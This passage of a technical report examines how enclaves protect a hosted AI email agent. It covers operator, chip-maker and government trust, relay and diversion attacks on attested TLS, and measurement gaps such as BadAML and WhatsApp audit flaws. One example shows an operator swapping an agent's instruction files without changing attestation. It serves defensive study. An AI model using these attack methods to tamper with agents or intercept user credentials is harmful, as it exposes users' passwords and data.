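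Independent hosts have the most to gain from POE. OVH announced servers with TDX in 2024, and a customer who rents a whole physical server from such a company has no proprietary cloud firmware between them and the chip. But the email agent's attestation report from such a server looks the same as one from a machine in an attacker's garage. Secret Network accordingly lets a machine on Azure join without manual approval, because Microsoft certifies it, while a machine elsewhere must be on a list or be approved by a vote.

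### The operator returns to the trust base

Enclaves were supposed to remove the need to trust the operator, but every scheme in the table still requires users to trust a hosting company. One reader of the Ritual employee's essay asked whether it meant that enclaves do not work and people should just trust Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

Flashbots replies that anyone who used Intel's or AMD's enclaves in a data centre was already relying on the data centre's owner to prevent physical attacks. An endorsement at least identifies that owner, so users can choose, sue or leave the company.

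The better reply is that an enclave can reduce the number of people the user must trust. On an ordinary rented machine, they include everyone with an administrator account, and an intruder could steal an administrator's password remotely. If the enclave's isolation holds against software attacks, an attacker needs equipment, a way past the guards and time at the right server. Google's data centres have six layers of physical access control, including biometric checks. An employee would probably need help from colleagues, any of whom might report the attempt.

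This is a real reduction, but it applies to individuals and not to the company as a whole. It also depends on the operator and the data-centre owner being different parties. A developer who rents servers from Google can give users good evidence that the developer cannot open them, but if the developer owns the servers, users have only its word.

### Orders from a government

A court or security agency can pressure the whole company. Dionna Glaze, who did much of the work to publish Google's firmware before moving to Apple in 2025, thinks removing the host from the trust boundary is a bad goal. She argues that no security layer has ever been bulletproof and that the purpose of the technology is "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive". She adds that a cloud company would be foolish to order its staff to steal from customers, because one whistleblower could destroy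 the business.

The equipment for tampering with an enclave is cheap, so the main obstacle is the people required. On an ordinary server, one administrator can satisfy an order by copying a file. With an enclave, the company may have to send staff to tamper with a running machine and keep all of them quiet. It can also truthfully tell the agency that it has no ordinary means of reading the data. Glaze's argument seems strong against routine requests but weak against an agency that badly wants one person's email. It also assumes a country where whistleblowers can speak out and customers can leave the company.

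*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* considers a harsher case, in which a government gives secret orders to both the cloud company and the chip maker. Its example is the US national security letter, a demand for records that comes with a gag order. The example is a poor one because these letters cover records about customers, not the content of their messages, and an order to release signing keys would need another legal basis. With such an order, the government could get the chip's keys from its maker and control of the user's connection from the cloud company, then run a false enclave that passed the user's checks. This scenario assumes that Intel and AMD keep the root keys of the chips they sell, which the essay concedes is speculative.

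The essay also claims that an order to only one of the two companies would not be enough. This seems too optimistic for current Intel servers, because a cloud company under orders has physical access and could use TEE.fail's method to extract a key without Intel's help. The key would come from a server on the cloud company's own list, so a custody check would pass.

### Trust in the chip maker

Changing hosts does not reduce the user's dependence on the chip maker. Gloria Z finds the origin of the keys the hardest part of the technology to accept. The company that certifies the keys, like anyone who steals one, could in principle sign a valid report for any program. A custody endorsement gives little protection against this, because a chip maker could certify a false key under the identity of a server that Google owns. Data-centre execution assurance should do better, because the forger would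 also need a signature from the right TPM.

Customers cannot inspect the design, supply chain or manufacture of the chips themselves. If a chipmaker lets an auditor into its factory, customers have to trust the auditor instead. Attestation would not detect a back door in the memory encryption, because every certificate and measurement would stay the same.

The chip maker usually has less access to the user's data than the operator does. Intel does not carry the email agent's traffic or run its server. To read the mail with a forged report, it would have to intercept the connection between the laptop and the server, or find an operator willing to help, and it would risk its whole processor business. Most users can reasonably accept that risk. A government that distrusts the United States has much more reason to worry, because Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American and switching between them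 does not change which government can compel them. Gloria Z, writing about enclaves as a means of verifying international AI agreements, thinks relying only on chip makers from one country is likely to be unacceptable.

### Open designs and keys from silicon

OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square develop security components with open designs that anyone can examine, and some open designs are already in commercial products such as Chromebooks. These components hold keys or check what a computer loads, and are far simpler than a server processor with encrypted memory. An open design also does not prove that the factory followed it. For this reason, the Trustless TEE Initiative is researching ways to inspect a finished chip without destroying it, as part of its effort to build enclave hardware that people can use without trusting Intel, AMD or a cloud company.

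Another line of research derives the key from the chip's own silicon. Manufacturing leaves tiny random differences between chips. A physically unclonable function is a circuit that turns those differences into a number, from which the chip can derive its secret key when needed. The manufacturer then does not have to generate the key or store it in fuses, so it need not have a copy to hand over. Attempts to probe the circuit also tend to disturb the differences and destroy the key.

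Even with such a key, somebody must still vouch that a given public key belongs to a real chip of the open design, because anyone can make a key pair in software. The key also would not protect the wires to main memory. DDRop produced a false measurement without stealing any signing key, so hiding the key better would not have prevented it.

All of this is years away from use in servers. The initiative's signing chip alone is a four-year programme, and its full enclave processor needs a feasibility study before anyone builds it.

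### Adding more operators

If no single operator deserves full trust, a user might spread the work over several. This strengthens integrity and weakens confidentiality.

Suppose each operator independently has a 5 percent chance of being dishonest or compromised, and the user sends the same task to *n* of them and compares the answers. A false answer escapes notice only if every operator returns it, which has a probability of at most 0.05*ⁿ*. But if every operator also holds the email password, one bad operator is enough to leak it, and the probability that at least one is bad is 1 − 0.95*ⁿ*.

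| Operators | Chance that a false answer goes unnoticed | Chance that the password leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 14.3% |
| 10 | About 1 in 10 trillion | 40.1% |

The figures for integrity are too optimistic because operators' failures are not independent. Ten operators with the same processor share its flaws, and ten in one country answer to the same government. Comparing answers is also harder for an agent than for a blockchain, because two uncompromised copies of a language model may word the same reply differently. The comparison has to happen before the agent acts, since otherwise each of the ten copies would send its own reply to the user's correspondents.

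If every machine has access to all the data, a government that can compel one operator can obtain all of it, even if the other operators are in different countries. Multi-party computation avoids this by giving each operator only a share. With three operators and a scheme in which any two shares reveal the secret, the chance of a leak in this example falls to about 0.7 percent. The method may be practical for a signing key, but not for a large model reading the user's mail.

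Running a second copy of the email agent with another operator guards against the first operator switching the agent off. But if both copies hold the password, it also raises the chance of a leak from 5 percent to almost 10.

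## Whether the user is connected to the attested machine

The operator can still get the user's password if the laptop sends it over a connection that ends at a machine other than the one that made the report. This is possible even if the processor has every fix, the server stands in a guarded building, and the email agent has answered the laptop's request with a fresh, genuine report containing the right measurement. Custody endorsements do not rule it out, because they describe the machine that made the report.

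### Binding a report to a connection

TLS lets the laptop verify which server it has reached. The server presents a certificate, in which a company that browsers trust ties a web address to a public key. The server then signs the messages exchanged so far to prove that it holds the matching private key. *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues, 2026) points out that TLS gives no assurance about the software and hardware behind the address. An attestation report identifies the software but not the connection, so attested TLS combines the report with TLS.

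To bind a report to a connection, the enclave puts a value that matches only that connection in the report's 64 free bytes. In TLS 1.3, the current version, each side sends half of a key exchange, and both compute a shared secret that an eavesdropper cannot compute. They use this secret and a running hash of their messages to derive handshake keys, which protect the rest of the set-up, and then application keys, which protect the password. Ideally, the value in the report would match the application keys.

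Designers have tried sending the report before, during and after this handshake. Intel's RA-TLS prepares the report beforehand and embeds it in the certificate. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) explains that this requires no change to the TLS library. Most of the systems discussed below send the report during the handshake, so that the client can first supply a random number. In other designs, the two sides complete an ordinary handshake and then exchange the report over the resulting connection.

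### Diversion to another enclave

Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led two 2026 studies of these protocols. One of them, *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026), examined RA-TLS and a draft internet standard that sends the attestation report during the handshake. Both protocols put the attestation report where the ordinary certificate would go, so the client never checks which server it has reached. An attacker can therefore divert the connection to any server that runs the same software in an enclave.

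This does little harm while every such enclave is secure, because the password still reaches the approved program. But an attacker who has compromised one enclave could use it against everyone who connects to that program. If the developer of the email agent publishes one measurement for all its customers, an attacker with an interposer on a single server in a garage could collect the passwords of every customer whose connection they can redirect.

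Checking the ordinary certificate as well as the report stops an outsider who intercepts traffic. It gives less protection against the operator, who often controls the domain and can obtain a certificate for any machine. *The Evolution of Remote Attested TLS*, a post on Flashbots' forum, points out that a user who has seen an attested certificate for a domain cannot assume that later connections to that domain are attested, because one domain can have several certificates.

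The laptop can keep the operator from diverting the connection only if it knows which physical machines are acceptable. Participants in the standards work have asked how a verifier would learn the right chip numbers, and Google's server registry and Intel's ownership endorsements are partial answers. Sakurai argues that diversion is a threat only if it leads to a machine open to physical attack, so proof that a trustworthy organisation owns the machine is enough. This argument assumes that nobody can break an enclave without physical access to the machine, but the software attacks of 2026 show that this is true only of machines with the latest fixes, if at all.

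### Seven bindings that allow relaying

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, studied a different attack, the relay attack, with AI agents as the motivating example. The attacker sits between the client and a genuine agent, obtains a genuine report from the agent and presents it to the client as its own. They started from a protocol in which they had already repaired the diversion problem, so any flaw they found would remain after that repair.

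They used ProVerif, a program that analyses protocols written in symbolic form. ProVerif treats the cryptography as perfect. It gives the attacker control of the network, plus any secrets that the researchers choose to hand over, and searches for a sequence of messages that violates a stated property. Here the property was, for every report *e* and all connection secrets *x* and *y*:

*if the client accepts e on a connection with secret x, and the agent issued e for a connection with secret y, then x = y*

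The researchers tested this at three levels, taking the secret to be the shared secret, the client's handshake key or the client's application key. A binding that holds for the application key also holds for the other two. They tried seven values for the 64 bytes:

| Value in the report | Includes a server key | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Random number from the client's first TLS message | No | Meta's original design |
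| Separate random number for attestation | No | – |
| Value computed from the client's first message | No | – |
| Server's public key | Yes | – |
| Attestation number and first-message value | No | – |
| Attestation number and public key | Yes | Edgeless Systems' Contrast; Cocos AI to version 0.8.2; an industry prototype; Meta's revised design |
| Attestation number, public key and first-message value | Yes | An earlier internet draft |

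All seven allowed relay attacks. The email agent described earlier hashes its public key together with the laptop's random number, so it has the same weakness as Contrast and Cocos AI.

What the attacker needs depends on whether the value includes a server key. If the report contains only the client's random number, the attacker can forward that number to a genuine agent and return the agent's report to the client. The attacker doesn't need to steal a secret, only to be on the network between the client and the agent, where an operator is by default. The same should be true of the other values without a server key, because they all come from messages that the attacker can forward.

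A public key in the report prevents this simple version, since the attacker cannot sign the handshake without the matching private key. ProVerif found an attack on these bindings once the researchers gave the attacker that key, but the analysis does not show how hard the key is to steal.

The researchers also concluded that it may be impossible for any report sent during the handshake to match the application keys. Those keys depend on the whole handshake up to the server's last message, and the report has to be finished before then. Their own repair within the handshake makes the report match the handshake keys instead, but they consider this insufficient because the client has not yet authenticated the server when those keys come into use.

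### Deployed systems and their repairs

SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) merges the two studies. It presents the seven bindings as part of the research on diversion, though the test concerned relaying, and associates CVE-2026-33697 with Contrast and with Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp. The official record, NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, lists only Cocos AI, a system for running AI computations on several parties' data, as the affected product, though it says the researchers demonstrated the same class of flaw in other implementations. It also says the attacker must first extract the enclave's temporary private key, through physical access, a side channel or a related processor attack, which the SC Media article omits.

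Sardar's group reported the problem in October 2025. The makers of Cocos AI published a detailed response in February 2026. In *TLS and TEEs*, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina accepted the finding and acknowledged that their protocol's security depended entirely on that one key staying secret. They also stressed that an attacker has to break the enclave's isolation to get the key, and that each connection uses a new one. No patch existed when the CVE appeared on March 26.

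Version 0.9.0 of Cocos AI changed the protocol. According to Oina and Miladinovic, in *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, the client and agent now complete the TLS handshake first, and the agent then puts this value in its report:

*Hash(public key, Exporter(label, random number))*

The exporter is a standard TLS function that lets both ends compute the same value from their connection's secrets. An attacker in the middle has one connection to the laptop and another to the agent. These connections have different secrets, so a report made for one fails the check on the other, even if the attacker has the agent's private key.

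Faulty verification code can undo a good design. In August, Cocos AI published two more advisories, each rated 9.1 out of 10 for severity. One concerned a verifier that could accept AMD reports with the 64-byte field empty or missing. A client with that fault makes no comparison, so an attacker should not need a stolen key to deceive it.

Edgeless Systems, whose Contrast runs packaged programs in enclaves, published an advisory on relay attacks in July, with a severity rating of 7.4. Meta's revised design includes the server's public key as well as a separate random number. This is a substantial improvement, because a relay attack on the original needed no stolen key. Still, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) wrote in September, in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, that Contrast and Meta's revised design remained vulnerable. They warn against concluding that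 these products are worse than their competitors, since closed products are harder for outsiders to check. On September 4, Privasys, another maker, moved attestation from during the handshake to after it. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, had archived its vulnerable prototype in July.

The September draft's count of 14 published advisories and database entries in this family overstates the number of separate discoveries. Three describe the same flaw in Cocos AI, and seven concern programs from Privasys. A critical advisory from Edgeless Systems is about undetected substitutions of program images, a measurement failure that would remain even if the connection were perfectly bound to the attested machine.

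Severity scores cannot support the draft's further inference that attested TLS is one of the weakest parts of the technology. The draft compares the CVE's score of 7.5 with 5.9 for Fabricked and 4.0 for Staleus, but relaying a connection to Cocos AI requires a stolen key, which an operator could steal using an attack such as Fabricked. WireTap and TEE.fail, which can defeat attestation outright, have no CVE score.

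### The search for a standard

The IETF has a working group on the problem, Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT). By autumn 2026 it had adopted a document on goals and use cases but no protocol, according to the IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*. The two competing proposals share four authors.

Under one proposal, early attestation, the attested machine sends a report during the handshake and can send more later. Yaron Sheffer asked the IETF's SEAT working group to adopt it in March 2026. Sardar objected that it changed how TLS derives its keys, which put it outside the group's charter, according to the minutes of the *SEAT Working Group meeting*. Sardar and colleagues have since argued that the proposal's binding still contains no shared secret and so permits relaying. They add that if the later reports solve the problem, the one in the handshake is needless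 complexity.

Sardar is also the lead author of the rival proposal, *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026). It sends reports only after the handshake, through an existing TLS extension mechanism, so an agent that stays connected for weeks could send new reports without reconnecting. The case for this design is strong, but it comes from people with a stake in it, and their formal analysis was still in progress when Sardar presented the work in April in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*.

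When attestation happens after the handshake, the connection works before the client has checked the report, so a program that doesn't wait for the check might send the password too early. Paul Wouters raised this risk at an earlier meeting, recorded in IETF's *SEAT*, and doubted that formal analysis could cover it. To address this, *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TLSLatch, a system that holds back outgoing traffic until verification succeeds. TLSLatch attests that the server's half of the key exchange came from inside the enclave, and it works with existing applications and TLS libraries.

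### How much a relay exposes

A successful relay lets the attacker read everything the laptop sends over that connection, including the email password, new documents and instructions. The attacker can pass the requests on to the genuine agent, so the replies look normal to the user. The relay does not expose files already in the agent's memory, but the password may be enough to open the whole mailbox. The attacker also cannot decrypt recordings of past connections, because TLS 1.3 uses the server's private key only for signing. If the client is a key broker, the attacker could receive the key to a company's model weights.

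For a system that includes its public key in the report, the relay attack adds less risk than its severity score suggests. An operator who can read the matching private key from an enclave's memory can probably wait and read the password there too. The attack matters more when the key leaks without the rest of the memory, as with the keys that TEE.fail recovered from an AMD virtual machine, or when the key comes from outside the enclave or from a faulty random-number generator. Sardar and colleagues cite a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, CVE-2025-62626, in which an instruction could return poor random numbers while signalling success. In such cases, a report bound to the connection's own secrets would protect a password that the older designs would expose.

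The repair needs no new hardware. Van Lare (2026) argues in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the failure was in one way of joining attestation to a connection, not in the hardware's root of trust. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells its own design, but the Cocos AI update supports the point because it uses the same 64-byte field on the same chips, with new software at both ends. The third premise is therefore easier to restore than the second. The third still depends on the second, because an operator with a stolen attestation key can forge a report containing the correct value for its own connection.

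## What the measurement leaves out

Even with a secure connection to the right enclave, a laptop can verify only what the hardware hashed at launch. The fourth premise requires that hash to cover everything that determines the agent's behavior. For example, if the email agent reads the address it sends backups to from an unchecked file on the operator's disk, the operator can redirect the user's documents without changing the attestation report.

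Apple, Meta, Google and Cohere already offer AI services in enclaves, so each has had to decide what to measure and what to show outsiders. Their services mostly answer single requests, such as summarising a group chat. An agent with a memory and a password is harder to measure, and is likely to share the gaps found in these services.

### How a client checks the server

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a service for requests that need a larger model than an iPhone can run. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's promise that phones would send data only to servers that attest to running publicly listed software. Each release goes into an append-only log. According to a copy of the announcement on ComputerBase, Apple also publishes the software image of every production release, normally within 90 days of logging it. 9to5Mac reports that Apple has put parts of the source code on GitHub. The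 service first ran on Apple's own servers. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announces its extension to Google Cloud, with Intel TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip, under the same requirements.

Meta's Private Processing uses AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's H100 to let WhatsApp users ask a model to summarise messages that Meta cannot read. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated in October 2026) describes what the app checks before it sends anything. The app contains AMD's root key, the minimum firmware versions and a public key belonging to Cloudflare, which keeps the log of releases. It checks AMD's signature on the attestation report and Cloudflare's signature on the hash of each component it expects. These components can include the virtual machine, the program inside it, the model and the system prompt (the model's standing instructions). Eligible researchers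 can get the binaries. Models and system prompts stay private, so outsiders can confirm that Meta registered a set of instructions but cannot read them.

Google's Private AI Compute has a different arrangement. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, report on an audit by the security company NCC Group and describe how a phone came to trust a server:

1. The phone's software contains a public key. Only a system that can use the matching private key can read the phone's request.
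2. A Google service called Keystore holds the private key and uses it only for a server that presents a valid token.
3. Borg Prime, which manages the programs on Google's network, issues the token after it has checked the server's attestation report.

The phone therefore relies on Google to have made the check. Anderson and colleagues conclude that this protects users well against a rogue administrator, but that Google as an organisation could still expose their data. They consider this unavoidable because Google designs the chips that run the model, and those chips must process readable data.

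That is true of the chips, but it doesn't mean that Google alone must check the reports. In the auditors' example of a company-wide attack, Borg Prime issues a false token to an altered front-end server. A phone that checked the report itself could detect the altered program, and Google would then need a back door in the chip or another method of attack.

Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes two ways to check the evidence from Model Vault Encrypted, which Cohere sells to companies. On AMD machines, a proxy program on the customer's side checks it. On Intel machines, Intel's verification service checks it and issues a result. The virtual machine starts from a read-only file system that the measurement covers, according to Cohere's *Encryption & Key Management*. If the expected measurement also comes from Cohere, a match shows only that Cohere is running the program it named.

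| Service | What the client checks | What outsiders can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Whether the attested software is in the public log | All production images, the log and parts of the source code |
| Meta Private Processing | The attestation report and Cloudflare's signature on each component | Binaries, for eligible researchers; not models or prompts |
| Google Private AI Compute, November 2025 | Whether the server can use a key that Google controls | Hashes of the server programs; more only with access from Google |
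| Cohere Model Vault Encrypted | The attestation report, through a proxy or Intel's service | A customer can check its own deployment |

### The audit of WhatsApp's design

Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to examine Private Processing before its launch. Six consultants worked on it in February 2025, with full access to the source code, and assumed that the attacker might be a Meta employee. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, list 28 findings: eight of high severity, four medium, four low and twelve informational. Meta fixed 16 of them, partly fixed four and left eight, all low or informational. The eight of high severity were:

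| Flaw | What it could have allowed | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The machine read settings after the measurement | An insider's code running inside the enclave | Fixed |
| The measurement left out tables describing the hardware | Reading and writing the enclave's memory | Fixed |
| Reports contained no random number from the client | Endless reuse of one stolen key and its report | Fixed |
| The app believed the firmware version in the report | Passing off vulnerable firmware as updated | Fixed |
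| The app accepted entries from any of Meta's logs | Use of a program registered only in a test log | Fixed |
| The server did not check the GPU's report | Use of a GPU in an unknown state | Fixed |
| Reports were not tied to Meta's own machines | Use of a chip whose keys someone had extracted | Partly fixed |
| Outsiders could not rebuild the image from source | A hidden back door in a binary | Partly fixed |

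The flaw in the first row shows how an input can go unmeasured. The virtual machine read a disk image from the host, which contained environment variables (named values that programs read at startup). Some of these variables determine which code the system loads, so an insider could have used one to load a program that copied every message. The attestation report would still have been valid, because the hardware had finished measuring before the machine read the disk. Meta now accepts only variables on a fixed list and limits their values to 50 characters, without most punctuation.

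Only the first two rows concern inputs missing from the measurement. The next four concern evidence that the app or the server failed to check. For example, the app did not compare the firmware version in the report with the one in AMD's certificate, so AMD's changing keys gave no protection. Meta fixed the missing random number by adding the client's TLS random number, but Sardar's group later found that this binding was open to relaying.

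A check can also run and have no effect. The auditors altered a component so it no longer matched its logged hash. The checking program printed an error and stopped, but the main service started anyway. Meta has fixed this as well. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) recommends testing what happens when components misbehave, which would have caught many of the problems.

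Meta had not fixed one low-severity flaw by the end of the review, and it matters more for agents than for summaries. Meta computed the logged hash of a folder of prompts or model files from the contents alone:

*digest = SHA-256(SHA-256(first file), SHA-256(second file), ...)*

The measurement hashes the files in alphabetical order but leaves out their names. Suppose the email agent has an instruction file called "newsletters", which tells it to send replies without asking the user, and another called "personal", which tells it to ask first. An operator could rename "newsletters" to "personal" and "personal" to "unused". The files would stay in the same order, so the digest would not change, but the agent would now answer personal emails without asking. Meta replied that these folders contain no code that the machine could run. This is a reasonable answer for a summary, but an agent's instructions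 determine what it does with a password.

NCC Group also audited the WhatsApp service and had 21 findings, according to heise online's *Writing Help*.

The same company's audit of Google's service took 100 person-days and produced eleven findings, none rated above medium. This result is hard to compare with Meta's, although it looks much better. Google excluded its AMD-based enclave platform from the audit, and the worst gaps in WhatsApp's measurement were in the corresponding part of its system.

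### BadAML

The missing hardware tables in WhatsApp's design are an example of a wider problem. When a computer starts, its firmware gives the operating system tables that describe the processors, memory and devices, following a standard called the Advanced Configuration and Power Interface (ACPI). The tables can include small programs, written in a language called AML, that the operating system runs to set up a device. On a rented virtual machine, the hypervisor writes the tables because it decides what virtual hardware the machine has.

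The operating system inside an enclave may therefore run code from the party the enclave should exclude. *BadAML* (Takekoshi, Mori et al., 2025) showed that a malicious cloud provider could use this to run any code inside a customer's confidential virtual machine and still pass attestation. Memory encryption does not stop the attack, because the enclave's own operating system reads and writes the memory. The measurement can also stay correct, because the firmware and operating system are genuine.

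Takekoshi and colleagues point out that earlier attacks depended on the design of a particular chip or operating system, whereas ACPI is a standard that many systems share. A microcode update from one chip maker would therefore not remove the problem. Each developer has to repair their own image, and some took a long time. The researchers presented the attack at Black Hat Europe in *AML Injection Attacks on Confidential VMs* (2024). Edgeless Systems' Contrast already assumed a hostile host in its threat model. An advisory for it came out on March 26, 2026, with a severity of 8.4, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-29914* (2026).

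Meta fixed the flaw by including a hash of the expected tables in the launch measurement. Its machines now start with a small custom bootloader, which checks the tables from the hypervisor against that hash. AMD had recommended another method, in which a virtual TPM, run by a more privileged program inside the enclave, records the tables. With either method, a verifier needs to know which tables are correct. The tables vary with the machine's memory and number of processors, so a developer may have to publish a separate value for each size of machine.

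### Connecting a hash to readable code

Suppose the email agent's developer has written two versions of the program. One sends the user's reply, and the other also saves a copy on the developer's server. Each version has a measurement of 96 hexadecimal digits, and both measurements look random. The developer publishes one of them on its website, the laptop finds the same value in the attestation report, and every check succeeds. The user now knows that the machine runs the program the developer chose, but not whether that program saves a copy of the reply.

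Publishing source code would not prove that the measured program is safe, because the developer could publish harmless source code with the hash of a different program. Publishing the binary helps more, because an expert can compute its hash and reverse-engineer it, but this is slow and a back door can be tiny. WhatsApp's image contained a customised Linux system with many of Meta's own compiled programs, and Hess and colleagues warn that changing a single instruction in one of them could be enough to create a back door.

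They give the example of the image's bootloader, which a developer compiled by hand at the time. An engineer could have substituted a version that compared only the first four bytes of the operating system's hash instead of all 32. Four bytes have about 4.3 billion possible values, so a computer can find another operating system whose hash starts with the same four. That search is infeasible for all 32 bytes, which have 2²⁵⁶ possible values. The altered bootloader would have passed normal tests and entered the public log as part of a legitimate release.

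A reproducible build connects the hash to the source:

1. The developer publishes the source code, the exact version of every outside component and the build instructions.
2. Someone with no ties to the developer builds the program on their own computer.
3. That person calculates the measurement that the processor would record for it.
4. If the result matches the value in the attestation reports, the enclave loaded the program that this source code describes.

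Ordinary build tools often insert dates, file paths and other incidental details, so two builds of the same source rarely match. The developer has to remove all of these differences. One competent outsider can then compare the builds for everybody, but each user still relies on such a person existing and on somebody having read the source.

Meta does not yet have fully reproducible images, so it uses signed build records in the meantime. An automated system builds the program and signs a statement of which source version it used and which file came out. This protects well against one engineer swapping a file by hand. But an outsider can verify only that Meta's build system made the statement, and cannot repeat the build to check it.

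### Public logs of releases

A developer could publish a trustworthy program, let experts rebuild it, and then run a different one for a few users. Release logs are meant to expose this. If the client accepts only programs listed in a public log, any program that receives a user's data will have a public record.

The log does not block a harmful release. Hess and colleagues describe the standard for WhatsApp as "eventual transparency", under which malicious code may run as long as somebody is likely to discover it later. The risk of discovery deters a company that fears for its reputation, but discovery does little to help a user whose password has already leaked.

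How much a log proves depends on its design. Many logs add each new entry to a tree of hashes called a Merkle tree, which lets outsiders check that nobody has removed or changed an old entry and, by comparing what each of them was shown, that everyone sees the same log. According to a footnote in Meta's white paper, Meta's log does not work this way. Cloudflare keeps a simple list and signs each hash together with a timestamp and a serial number, so it could sign a hash without listing it, and the app would accept that hash.

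Meta replied to the auditors that such an attack needs the cooperation of two companies, and said that later versions would let others verify the entries cryptographically. Needing a second company is a strong obstacle for a rogue employee but a weaker one for a government, since Meta and Cloudflare are both American.

Google publishes the hashes of its server programs in a ledger before the programs handle requests. But Anderson and colleagues found that auditors needed access to Google's internal systems to verify anything, so only Google and the people it admitted could tell whether the service had been compromised. The instructions for auditors also did not explain how to validate the keys that sign releases, so auditors who followed them would have accepted a malicious key. Google responded that it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence and confirm that it includes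 only programs that third parties can examine.

### Keeping an operator from choosing its victim

An operator who has broken into one server gains the most by routing a particular person's requests to it. Apple and Meta both list "non-targetability" as a requirement, meaning that an attacker should have to compromise the whole system to reach a chosen user.

Suppose an operator has extracted the keys of one server in a thousand. If the operator can choose where each request goes, it can read a journalist's next request. If servers are assigned at random, it has a 0.1 percent chance of reading any given request. The chance that it reads at least one of *n* requests is 1 − 0.999*ⁿ*, which is 9.5 percent after 100 requests and 31 percent after one request a day for a year. Random routing therefore protects a single secret well but a regular user much less. Even when the operator does read a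 request, it does not know whose it is unless the contents reveal it.

To achieve this, the service must admit only genuine users without learning who they are. Meta's design works in these steps:

1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential, which shows that it belongs to a real WhatsApp user but not which one.
2. It sends an encrypted request through a relay run by Fastly, another internet company, which removes the phone's network address.
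3. Meta's gateway checks the credential and picks a server without knowing the user.

Fastly sees the address but not the contents. Meta's gateway sees neither, because only the enclave can decrypt the inner connection. For some features, later traffic goes directly to the chosen server and may reveal the address to Meta, which then relies on random selection, a limit on retries and a minimum number of servers to choose from.

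Small details can undo this anonymity. Hess and colleagues found that Meta could have recognised a user's requests by giving that user a unique encryption key. Phones now get the keys from Fastly. Google uses a similar relay, run by Cloudflare and Fastly, but Anderson and colleagues found that timing could still identify people. If only one person requests a token at a given moment and one request arrives just afterwards, both probably came from the same person. A user who often uploads large documents is also easy to recognise. Google replied that having many simultaneous users makes such matching difficult.

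These designs suit short requests better than agents. The email agent stays on one machine for weeks and logs in to a mailbox under the user's name. Even if the user rented the machine anonymously, the operator might identify them from the mail service's traffic or the agent's daily pattern. The operator could then attack the machine the agent already runs on, without having to route the user anywhere.

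### Who may change the program

Meta releases a new base image every week with the latest operating system fixes, so a user of Private Processing cannot approve one version of the program and keep using it. The app accepts any unexpired release that carries Cloudflare's signature and is not on the list of withdrawn releases. Cloudflare records Meta's releases but does not promise to judge the code, so Meta can change what happens to a user's messages as long as it leaves a record.

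Meta sometimes delays publishing a binary, typically for up to 90 days, because it contains a security fix that other companies have not yet announced. Following the audit, base images expired after three weeks. An image could therefore process messages and expire more than two months before researchers could examine it. Hess and colleagues recommended that Meta commit to a maximum delay, and that an outside reviewer examine any release Meta has to withhold.

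Meta also writes the WhatsApp app, which contains the rules for which servers to accept. An update to the app could lower the required firmware version or replace Cloudflare's key. Meta's white paper does not include the app in its list of components for the log. Apple and Google likewise write the phone software that determines which servers to trust, so their users depend on the same company for both the servers and the software that checks them.

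Users can learn of changes if they look for them. WhatsApp can produce a report of each request, with the messages it sent, the attestation report and Cloudflare's signature, but this is off by default. Researchers can use these reports to check which release handled a request, and most people will depend on researchers to warn them of a problem.

The email agent's user could accept only one exact measurement and approve each new one. The developer could then no longer change the agent without the user's consent, but known flaws would stay open until the user responded, and few users could judge an update. A more practical rule would require two independent signatures on every release. Hess and colleagues proposed this within Meta, where one engineer would take responsibility for the contents and a member of a separate security team would confirm that the logged hash came from the automated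 build. For an agent that holds passwords, the second signer would ideally work for a different organisation.

### Changes after start-up

A launch measurement does not change if an attacker takes over the program a week later. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists vulnerable code inside the enclave and applications that record their users' data among the risks that confidential computing does not protect against.

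A service can still limit what may change. Meta's virtual machine loads its main program once, at start-up, and must restart to load another version. It restarts regularly. For each connection, it makes a new attestation report with signed hashes of the components it loaded beyond the base image. Administrators cannot log in. One channel to the host stays open to refresh the list of withdrawn releases and diagnose faults. The program that handles this channel is part of the measured image, so researchers can see which commands it allows.

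Settings are harder to control than programs. Anderson and colleagues could not tell whether some of Google's programs depended on configuration files that affect security but are missing from the log. Apple's security guide has an appendix on services that accept new configuration while a server is running, according to the contents list on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents. Researchers can use the appendix to find services to examine, but whether a setting can weaken privacy depends on what each service does with it.

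An agent changes far more than these services do. The email agent stores the user's corrections, receives new instructions and may download a description of a new tool. The enclave could hash each item as it arrives and include the result in its next report, much as the processor hashes pages at launch. But a verifier can check a hash only against an expected value. For a public program, thousands of customers can share that value, and experts can examine the program for all of them. Nobody can publish an expected value for one user's private memory, so the laptop would have to keep its own record of every approved change.

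## What attested code proves about an agent's behaviour

Even if a measurement covers the email agent's program, its model, its instructions and every memory the user has approved, the agent could still forward the user's documents to a stranger. The fifth premise of the argument for enclaves is that the measured code does what the user needs. A hash cannot show this, so the evidence has to come from people who read the code or test the agent's behaviour.

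### Identity, correctness and conduct

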